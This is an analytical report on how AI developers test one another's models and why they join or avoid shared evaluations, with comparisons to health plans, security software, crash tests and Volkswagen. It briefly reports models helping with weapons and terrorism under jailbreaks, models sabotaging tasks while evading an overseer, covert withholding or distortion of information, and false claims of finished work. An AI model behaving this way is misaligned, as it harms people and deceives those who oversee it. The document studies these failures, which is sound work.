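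The companies' models differed most clearly in how willing they were to cooperate with misuse, where a simulated user asks for help with something harmful. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to give detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons or planning terrorist attacks. According to the summary of Anthropic's report, the first three needed little more than a direct request, but heise describes a lot of repetition and flimsy excuses.

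Anthropic also tested whether models could carry out subtle sabotage without an overseer noticing. The Claude models succeeded more often, but mainly because they were better at agent tasks in general. Allowing for that difference, o4-mini was relatively effective. The raw success rates therefore reflect general ability as well as skill at evading oversight.

### Why the companies declined to rank the models

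OpenAI warned against drawing "sweeping claims" from the results, because it knew its own models far better than Anthropic's and had different access to the two sets of models. Anthropic's tests had similar limitations. Most of them gave models their tools in a text format that did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some required the tester to write the beginning of the model's answer, which OpenAI's API did not allow outsiders to do. Anthropic also used Claude to summarise and score much of the output, and Claude may score answers like its own more highly.

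Several of these biases probably favoured Claude. OpenAI's conversational attacks targeted weaknesses in OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's software suited Anthropic's models. Nobody has measured these effects, so readers cannot simply correct for them. The large differences are more trustworthy. For instance, o3 and GPT-4.1 differed widely on misuse, although both are OpenAI models and used the same API.

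The disclaimers had limited effect on how others presented the exercise. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* described it as helping businesses choose the models that work best for them. A business could reasonably have used the reports to decide what to test for itself, but not to pick a supplier.

### The incentives of reciprocal testing

Each company knew that its rival was writing a report about it. This gave both a reason to be fair, because a careless accusation could invite another in return, but also a reason to be lenient, and an outsider may struggle to tell fairness from leniency. OpenAI's correction of the grading errors against Claude could reflect either motive, although OpenAI published examples that readers can judge for themselves. Both companies also reported results that favoured the other. OpenAI found that Claude was better at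 following the instruction hierarchy, and Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than Opus 4 on most measures. These results are evidence that the companies were not simply promoting their own models, but they do not rule out an unspoken agreement to keep the tone mild.

Anthropic concluded that no model was egregiously misaligned, which suited both companies, and both could present themselves as open to scrutiny. The next day, however, the Guardian published *ChatGPT offered bomb recipes and hacking tips during safety tests* (2025), based on Anthropic's tests of GPT-4.1. Anthropic had tested the model through the API with some safeguards relaxed, not the ChatGPT product, so the headline was misleading about what an ordinary user could expect. A developer considering a joint exercise would still have to expect such coverage.

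OpenAI was partly protected from the publicity because it had launched GPT-5 in early August and could attribute the problems to older models. Both companies tested only released models, so the findings could not delay either company's next launch. These terms made it easier to take part but made the exercise less useful as a check on new models.

Each company also learned from the other's methods. OpenAI welcomed Anthropic's tests of unusual subjects such as spirituality and whistleblowing, and Anthropic said that testing OpenAI's models had helped it improve its own tools. But the exchange also carries risks. OpenAI's test prompts passed through Anthropic's systems, and a company that kept such prompts could train its next model on them. Testing a rival's model at length also reveals weaknesses useful to a competitor's sales staff as well as its safety researchers.

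Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools in August, after the testing but before publication. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* attributes the decision to an alleged breach of Anthropic's terms of service by OpenAI programmers who used Claude while building new GPT models. The cut-off shows how a commercial dispute could end reciprocal testing, since each company controls access to its own models.

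### What changed in GPT-5

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was substantially less sycophantic, hallucinated less and resisted misuse better than its predecessors. The company credited part of the improvement on misuse to "Safe Completions", a training method that teaches a model to give as much help as it safely can instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal.

These are the areas in which Anthropic had criticised OpenAI's models, but OpenAI has not shown that the exercise caused the changes. OpenAI described Anthropic's findings as broadly in line with research priorities it already had, and named no feature of GPT-5 that it added because of them. The timing also makes a large effect unlikely, since Anthropic was testing in June and July and GPT-5 came out in early August. The evidence that GPT-5 improved came from OpenAI's own tests. Anthropic did not rerun its tests on GPT-5, which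 would have given readers a rival's measurement of the improvement.

### The 2026 agreement that lapsed, and the tools that remained

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a second round in 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that September. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a legally binding agreement would have given each company API access to the other's commercially available models, but not to unreleased ones. Both would have promised not to keep the other's data, which would have reduced the risk of either company training on the other's tests.

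Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the talks reached the contract stage and then lapsed. The 2025 exercise was voluntary and both companies completed it, so Ehsan goes too far in seeing this as a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. But the failure does show how easily a developer can walk away from an agreement it has never announced.

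No second round has appeared, and no third developer has joined on reciprocal terms. Companies have instead tested rivals' models without being tested in return. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported finding "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, in o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

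Anthropic has also released several of its tools for anyone to use, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. Petri, released in October 2025, uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. Bloom, released in December, automatically builds sets of tests for a chosen behaviour. In January 2026, Petri 2.0 added 70 scenarios and measures to make it harder for models to recognise a test. AuditBench, released in March, is a set of 56 models with deliberately hidden behaviours that researchers can use to check whether their auditing methods work.

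In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (July 2026) used Petri to test models from six developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They ran each scenario 20 times per model and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classify the results, which avoids having Claude grade Claude. But they warned against ranking the models, because they had found their main sabotage scenario by repeatedly adjusting it against a few of them, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A slightly different version might have exposed failures in the others. Sharing the software and changing the judge remove some of the bias of the 2025 exercise, but the testers still choose which models to search hardest for failures.

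## Why some developers join a common test and others stay out

No other developer has joined OpenAI and Anthropic in testing each other's models, and most other voluntary schemes lack at least one large American developer. A well-known argument in economics predicts much wider participation, because buyers should assume the worst of any company that withholds its results. Several of the argument's assumptions don't hold for AI, which helps explain which developers stay out.

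### The disclosure argument

In papers published independently in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller that knows the quality of its product and can prove it at no cost, while buyers know only what range of quality to expect. They showed that buyers will take silence as a sign of low quality, so every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose. Economists call this process unravelling.

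Suppose five developers have models of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and buyers will pay one unit of money for each point of quality. Buyers cannot tell which model is which, so they value each silent developer's model at the average quality of the silent group. If nobody discloses, that average is 3, and developers 4 and 5 both gain by publishing their test results. The average for the remaining three is 2, so developer 3 discloses. The average then falls to 1.5, and developer 2 discloses too. Developer 1 now gains nothing by staying silent, because buyers can work out its model's quality from its silence.

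Now suppose that taking the test and publishing the result costs each developer 1.2 units.

| Developers that have disclosed | Value of staying silent | What the best silent developer would keep after disclosing | Its decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 | Developer 5 discloses |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 | Developer 4 discloses |
| 4 and 5 | 2 | 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 | Developer 3 stays silent |

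Unravelling stops there because developer 3 would have to pay 1.2 to correct buyers who undervalue it by one point. The published scores average 4.5, although the true average of the five models is 3. According to *Competition and disclosure incentives* (Jin, 2005), Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that a cost of disclosure generally produces a threshold like this one, and only sellers above it disclose.

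Whether a developer publishes depends on buyers' expectations as well as the cost. If buyers expected developer 3 to publish, they would assume that any silent developer was 1 or 2 and value it at 1.5. Developer 3 would then prefer to publish and keep 1.8. So once publishing is customary, it can continue at a cost that would have prevented it from starting.

### Where the argument fails for AI

Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) list two conditions for full disclosure: the market knows that the company always has the information, and disclosure is free. The first condition often fails for AI, because buyers cannot tell whether a developer has a test result. To them, a developer with an excellent result in one of CAISI's private evaluations looks the same as one with a terrible result or one that never took the test.

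Buyers also have to notice when a developer publishes no safety results, and care about it. When the Beijing company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published no results of its own on safeguards or resistance to attack, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A joint congressional report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Those buyers may not have noticed the missing safety results, or may have cared more about price, but the omission did not keep these models out of the American market.

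Noise in the tests weakens the incentive further. Suppose buyers distrust the test in the example and move only halfway from the industry average of 3 towards any published score. They would value developer 5 at 4 after a perfect result. After paying 1.2 for the test, developer 5 would keep 2.8, less than the 3 it gets by saying nothing, so even the best developer would not take the test.

The argument also assumes that everyone agrees on what a good result is. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), an article about company disclosures, argues that a company can do better by staying silent when it is unsure what its audience prefers. AI developers face this problem whenever a test measures a dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in software. No score pleases both customers and worried officials, so no developer has a clear reason to go first.

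Even a developer with a good safety result may prefer not to publicize it. Jin describes an example from a 1986 paper by Milgrom and John Roberts, in which a cigarette maker does not advertise that its cigarettes are less addictive than its rivals' because the advertisement would remind smokers that all cigarettes are addictive. A developer that advertised how rarely its model deceives people would similarly risk reminding them that AI models can deceive.

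### Voluntary tests of health plans and security software

American health plans offer a good test of the theory, because for years they could choose whether to publish standard measures of their quality. Jin studied health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which mostly cover treatment only by doctors in their own networks, from 1991 to 1998. A nonprofit, the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), offered accreditation for $10,000, and preparing for it cost a plan another $20,000 to $90,000. NCQA also invited plans to publish standard statistics, such as how many women they screened for breast cancer, and charged nothing for taking part.

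By the end of 1998, only 36% of health plans had applied for NCQA accreditation, and in each of the previous three years about 30% had released the statistics for which NCQA charged no fee. The fee therefore cannot have been the main obstacle, though plans still had to pay to collect the data. The plans that disclosed tended to be larger, which let them spread the cost over more patients. They also tended to be older and more often belonged to a chain.

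Jin also found that counties with more HMOs were more likely to have at least one plan that disclosed, and their first application for accreditation came earlier, but a smaller share of their plans disclosed. Jin's explanation is that plans disclosed to stand out from rivals that didn't, so a plan had less to gain once a competitor had disclosed. The study shows a correlation and cannot prove that competition caused the pattern. But if AI developers behave the same way, more competition could produce a few companies with well-tested models and many with untested ones.

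Plans with poor scores were also more likely to stop publishing them. *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO’s Subsequent Public Disclosure* (McCormick, Himmelstein, Woolhandler and colleagues, 2002) followed 329 plans that had published their scores in 1997. The next year, 161 (49%) withdrew. The odds of withdrawing were 3.6 times as high for plans in the lowest third of scores as for those in the highest third. Of the plans that published in 1998, 23% withdrew the following year, and the odds were 5.7 times as high for the lowest third as for the highest.

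About half of the plans that withdrew still collected their scores and sent them to NCQA but refused to let the public see them, so cost does not explain most of these withdrawals. NCQA still allowed such plans to seek accreditation, so they lost little by refusing. McCormick and colleagues point out that the average published score could rise while the quality of care fell. They knew each plan's score only from the year before it withdrew, so they probably underestimated the link between low scores and withdrawal, since a plan whose score had since improved would have had good reason to stay.

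Some companies that had done very well in a leading test of security software later left it. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the test each year by imitating real hackers' methods and recording which attacks each vendor's product detects. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports that Microsoft withdrew from the 2025 test in June and that SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. Microsoft said it wanted to concentrate on its security programme and new products. SentinelOne (2025) praised MITRE but said it was prioritising its product and engineering work, and Palo Alto Networks said it was refocusing its engineering and testing resources.

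Palo Alto Networks had detected every attack technique in the previous two tests, by its own account. SentinelOne had detected all 80 simulated attacks in 2024, according to Viscusi's *SentinelOne Excels in 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. Vendors with records like these have little to gain from another good score, because buyers already think highly of them, and a bad score could hurt them. The 2025 test was riskier for them because it included cloud systems for the first time. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that the test takes a lot of vendors' resources and that his team may have made it too hard that year. He also admitted that MITRE had stopped holding a yearly forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives.

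Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called the test "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of better security. CrowdStrike itself took part in 2025, so he was not defending a decision by his employer to stay out. If he is right, the vendors that left may have used their engineers' time sensibly. They may also have expected to do badly, but nobody can check this without their test results.

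Techzine reports 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. A decline like this can lead more vendors to drop out, because buyers may wonder why a well-known vendor is missing when 29 take part, but absence is normal when only 11 do. Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, argues in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* that independent tests remain valuable because customers often cannot see how security products work.

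### Which AI developers take part

American AI developers have joined some kinds of shared testing much more readily than others.

| Scheme | Developers taking part | Large American developers missing |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | Microsoft |
| CAISI agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Meta, as of June 2026 |
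| METR's pilot, early 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Microsoft and xAI, which METR did not name as participants |
| METR working inside the company, late 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI |
| Testing each other's models, 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI |

The schemes with the most participants are those in which developers reveal the least to the public. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight. CAISI keeps most of its results confidential. METR published its pilot report but avoided comparing the companies. The two schemes with the fewest participants were the most likely to produce detailed public criticism of a named developer. Fear of publicity could explain this pattern, but so could government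 pressure, since the American government runs or sponsors the two largest schemes.

There is direct evidence of government pressure to join. The May 2026 agreements came a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering mandatory review of models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A company that expects mandatory review may volunteer in the hope of avoiding it or shaping the rules. Tom's Hardware counted every major American frontier developer as a participant but overlooked Meta. In June the White House publicly urged Meta to submit its models as its competitors had, according to Hale (2026), *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, and Moon (2026), *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*.

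Meta had joined METR's pilot, so it was not avoiding outside testers altogether. In April, it had also called reliability, security and user protections "more important than ever" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. Its absence from CAISI's programme may therefore have had more to do with the terms or the tester than with testing itself.

Government contracts give developers another reason to cooperate. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will help evaluate AI when the federal government buys it for USAi, a government AI service. But the hope of federal sales is not the only reason developers cooperate. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons, and President Trump and the defence secretary announced that the whole government would phase out its products over six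 months. Anthropic still renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI. It may have wanted to keep a working relationship with one part of a hostile government, or it may have found the tests useful.

Reputation probably matters more to OpenAI and Anthropic than to the others, because the chief executives of both have publicly promised outside evaluators close access. Staying out would look worse for a company that has made such a promise. Anthropic's explanation, that evaluators can vouch for safety evidence it will not publish, fits the disclosure argument well. A developer that believes it has good evidence but cannot show it to buyers has an incentive to show it to someone buyers trust.

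OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. A company would be unlikely to do this if it saw government testing only as a burden, though an established participant may also expect the tester's demands to be harder for its rivals to meet.

A developer that joins needs staff to prepare a version of the model without safeguards, answer the testers' questions, find people for interviews and check drafts for confidential material. Much of this work is the same whether the company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it is hardest on small developers, as the cost of accreditation was on small health plans. The largest developers can spare the staff, and secrecy is probably their greater concern because a leak to a competitor is hard to undo.

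### Testing without the developer's consent

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer cannot keep it out of a test. To evaluate GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on servers it controlled. It used the settings that Z.ai recommended and first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that the model was working properly. Then it ran its own tests, including private ones. Because CAISI did not use Z.ai's service, Z.ai could not record the questions. Z.ai also had no say over how long the tests lasted or what CAISI published.

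Outsiders can also buy access to a closed model, but its developer can end that access, as Anthropic did with OpenAI, or change the model or its filters without telling the tester. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either once people have copies.

Like any tester with only the model, CAISI could not examine Z.ai's training or monitoring, or the filters on its hosted service. Timing can also limit testing. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, explaining that the hosting arrangement had restricted them to a selection of their tests. They estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which made the estimate less certain than those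 for other models.

An outside test is most useful when the developer has already published its own favourable results. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested that its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on, and put the gap at about eight months. It chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. A closed developer that published equally selective results would face no such check unless it agreed to one or an outsider could buy enough access.

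### Whether open-weight developers pay a penalty

Government testing treats open-weight developers more harshly in one respect. NIST's list of CAISI's publications since September 2025 includes evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, but none devoted to an American developer's model. The Chinese companies have had their models' weaknesses described in public, while OpenAI and Anthropic have had unreleased models tested privately. A developer could reasonably count this as a disadvantage of releasing its weights.

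But nationality seems to matter more than openness. OpenAI's gpt-oss is also open-weight, and CAISI tested it in 2025 as one of four American models to compare with DeepSeek's. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says that the administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

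Releasing open weights also helps a developer whose model does well. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and none of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried hijacked the model while it worked as an agent. Buyers have more reason to believe these findings from an American government institute than from Z.ai, and Z.ai did not have to spend staff time on the test or negotiate access. In terms of the worked example, open weights can bring a good developer's cost of disclosure close to zero. But a developer whose model does poorly can't keep its results private.

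### Whether a government tester favours domestic firms

CAISI's choice of subjects clearly favours American companies, but there is less evidence of bias in its measurements. Its severe 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. It also found that one American model cost 35% less to run, on average, than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. But in May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which a tester determined to make DeepSeek look bad would have had little reason to publish.

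CAISI also took some care to get the best results from the Chinese models. For the mathematics tests it used a special prompt from Z.ai; without it, the scores would have been 5–10% lower. The comparison of safeguards was less even. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' outside filters switched on, as ordinary customers get them, but tested GLM-5.2 without any filters that Z.ai might apply to its own service. This is the right comparison for someone who plans to download the model, because the download does not include the filters and users can also remove the model's own refusals. It may be unfair to Z.ai's hosted service, and CAISI warned that tests through that service could give different results.

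The Kimi K3 results can reflect badly on its developer or on its American rivals, depending on how they are presented. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The headline of Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, presents this as a Chinese failure. But someone worried about hacking could read the same figures as a warning about the American models. The institutes did not name those models in the comparison, and they tested them with outside filters disabled, so the figures do not measure what an ordinary customer could have done with them.

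Political influence could affect later results. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials. It also reported that some critics feared officials might soften findings to suit the technology industry, and that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The halt seems to have been only partial, because NIST's list includes new draft guidance and an evaluation of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that Z.ai released in mid-August. But if the centre kept publishing evaluations of Chinese models while withholding other research, the published record would become even more one-sided.

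Political favour also varies among American companies. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job of CAISI director after four days in 2026. According to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware, White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. A developer on bad terms with the government may therefore doubt that a government tester will treat it fairly, even if the tester's methods are sound.

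## How a developer can raise its score without making a safer model

A developer that joins a common test may still be able to choose which of its results the public sees. The best-documented example is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that started in 2023. Visitors type a question, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a rating for each model. The ratings measure what users like, so they are a poor guide to safety, but developers could also raise their scores on a safety test by choosing which results to make public.

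### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's open-weight models to users less often than it showed closed models.

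The researchers looked for unannounced models by collecting 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025, and the models' answers about their own identity. They traced 27 private models to Meta in March alone, shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta tested 16 more on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had ten private models over the three months, the startup Reka had one, and no academic laboratory had any. Developers saw the ratings of their private models and did not have to publish them, so a company could test many variants and release only the one that users liked best.

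Each contest also gives a developer a real user's question to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% between them. One reason for the gap was private variants, since each one brings in more questions. Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. A company that ran its own model for Arena received every question sent to that model, whereas a company whose model someone else hosted could often request only 20% of the data.

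To measure how much Arena data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was 23.5% for the copy trained with no Arena data, 42.7% for the copy with 30%, and 49.9% for the copy with 70%. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the same copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate without improving its exam score.

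Arena objected, fairly, that ArenaHard has no human voters and does not represent the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings of ordinary models closely match Arena's, but the two might not match for a model trained on Arena's questions. The experiment shows that a developer could gain a lot on a closely related test, but not how much any company gained on the live leaderboard.

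Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, that it had published this policy in March 2024, and that big laboratories enter more models because they build more. By its count, Cohere had tested nine private models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. That answers the charge that Arena shut Cohere out, but the policy still gives the most help to companies that can afford to build 27 variants.

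### Why the best of many entries scores too high

The two sides disagreed most about how many points a developer gains by publishing only its best result, and basic probability theory settles much of that disagreement.

Suppose a developer enters N equally good models, each with a true rating of μ. Because of random variation in the votes, each model receives a measured rating of μ + σZ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The developer publishes only the highest rating.

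The highest of N independent draws is below some value x only if every draw is below x. If Φ(x) is the probability that one draw is below x, the probability that all of them are is Φ(x) multiplied by itself N times, or Φ(x)^N. From this one can calculate the average of the highest draw:

c(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and the integral runs over all values of x. The published rating is then, on average, μ + σ·c(N). With a single entry c is zero and the rating is fair. With ten entries c is about 1.54, and with 27 it is about 2.0.

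The table assumes noise of 10 points, which is realistic for a new model on Arena, where a model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed. On a chess-style scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the noise in a rating is roughly 350 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 10 points after 1,200 votes.

| Entries | Average gain, independent noise | Average gain, correlation 0.5 | Average gain, correlation 0.9 |
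|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 15.9 | 7.1 |

A developer with 27 independent entries would gain 20 points on average without improving anything. Even with models that were really 15 points worse than a rival's, it would score higher about two times in three if the rival entered only once.

The gain shrinks when the same luck affects every entry. For example, an unusually easy list of questions raises all the entries' scores. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the average gain is σ·√(1−ρ)·c(N), because the developer can benefit only from the part of the noise that differs between entries.

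Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, as if they were different models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped. Each margin was about ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10 if these are the usual 95% margins, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Arena was right that its measurements had not failed, but a developer allowed to keep the higher score would still have ranked above those four models.

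The study's simulations are a weaker guide to the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points from ten variants in one place, and at about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena said they had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula gives about 14 points for independent entries with that many votes, so Arena's estimate is plausible. An 11-point gain could still move a model up two or three places where scores are as close together as in the Aya test.

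Arena also argued that the bias fades as people vote on the published model. New votes are free of it because the developer did not select them. If the site pools old and new votes, a 20-point bias falls to 10 points once the model has as many new votes as old ones, and to 2 points once it has nine times as many, though most of the publicity may have passed by then.

Fresh votes do not remove an advantage that comes from real differences between variants. The researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Cohere's internal tests had rated both as strong candidates for release. Arena considers it good that its site helps developers find their best model. That is right if "best" means most popular with users, but the most popular version may not be the safest. Users might, for instance, prefer one that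 flatters them or seldom refuses.

A developer can also train a model repeatedly with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, and keep the version that scores best. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard compared image classifiers trained with up to 10,000 seeds. Most had similar scores, but it was "surprisingly easy" to find one that did much better or worse than average.

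Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 5% of dangerous requests, and its developer runs a safety test on ten equally safe versions that fail on different requests. The best version will show a failure rate of about 4.0% if the test has 1,200 requests, and about 4.7% if it has 12,000. A longer test therefore reduces what the developer can gain by picking the luckiest version, but it costs more to run and grade.

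### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private result permanently, to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, and to treat all developers alike when showing or retiring models. They counted 205 models that Arena had quietly stopped showing to users, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

Arena at first promised to label scores provisional only when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, if a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until it receives enough new votes after release, regardless of how many variants the developer tested. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

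Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets developers test several private variants, with no fixed limit on the number, receive the results privately, and withdraw the variants. Arena also continues to share users' conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help improve those models. The new rules therefore reduce the gain that comes from luck but largely preserve the advantage in data.

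Arena has since started to measure something closer to safety. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, on 8 October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, which uses real sessions with AI agents to track failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims that a task is finished. Developers have as much reason to choose a favourable variant for this index as for a popularity ranking, and perhaps more if customers start asking for the score.

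### Cars built for the test

Carmakers faced similar temptations before AI developers did. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that crash-tests cars, introduced a "small overlap" test. In this test, a car hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour with only a quarter of its width, as when a front corner hits a tree. Until 2016 IIHS published ratings for the driver's side only. By then 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these had earned the top rating, "good".

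IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that all had a good rating for driver protection. In these tests, one would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

Six of the seven therefore did worse, but some of the differences meant little. IIHS thought the differences in the Honda CR-V and Hyundai Tucson could be normal variation between tests. The Buick Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides, but it lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. The other four showed a clear structural difference. The Toyota RAV4 was the worst. Its passenger's side caved in up to 13 inches further than its driver's side, and the door came open. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked the same on both sides, yet the passenger's side was substantially weaker, probably because their makers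 had used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side.

These companies had not cheated. Their cars did protect drivers better, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side because every car on the road has a driver. But a buyer could easily have assumed that a good rating covered the whole front of the car.

The RAV4 and the CR-V both did well when IIHS also ran an older crash test, which hits 40% of the car's width, on their passenger sides. In countries where drivers sit on the right, testers already crashed that side, and many carmakers sell the same design worldwide. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so companies had much less reason to strengthen both sides against it. Tailoring a product to several testers who look for different weaknesses is harder than tailoring it to one.

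IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017 and required at least an acceptable result for its highest award. In a round of tests reported by FenderBender (2018), five of seven small SUVs earned a good passenger-side rating. These may not be the same models as in 2016, so the two groups are not a precise before-and-after comparison.

Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche cheated on emissions tests with software installed in about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software detected when a car was being tested, switched the pollution controls fully on for the test, and reduced them in normal driving. On the road, some of the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit.

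Federal and Californian regulators uncovered Volkswagen's software after independent analysis, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Repeating the official test would not have exposed it, because the cars would have passed again. EPA then added checks for such software to its oversight of carmakers. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. A voluntary AI tester that found the same kind of deception could do little more than publish the finding and remove the model from a list.

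### The same problems in AI models

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on the test questions. If the exact questions leak, the model may memorise the answers. Training on similar questions also helps, as the ArenaHard experiment showed, and is harder to detect because there is no copied text to find. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of Arena's questions from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025, so a developer with the December questions already had part of the January test.

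A developer can raise its score without making a safer model even if it has no bad intentions. If it trains on a large collection of internet text, it can take in published test questions without noticing, and if it trains on its own customers' conversations, it may learn what the test's users like to ask.

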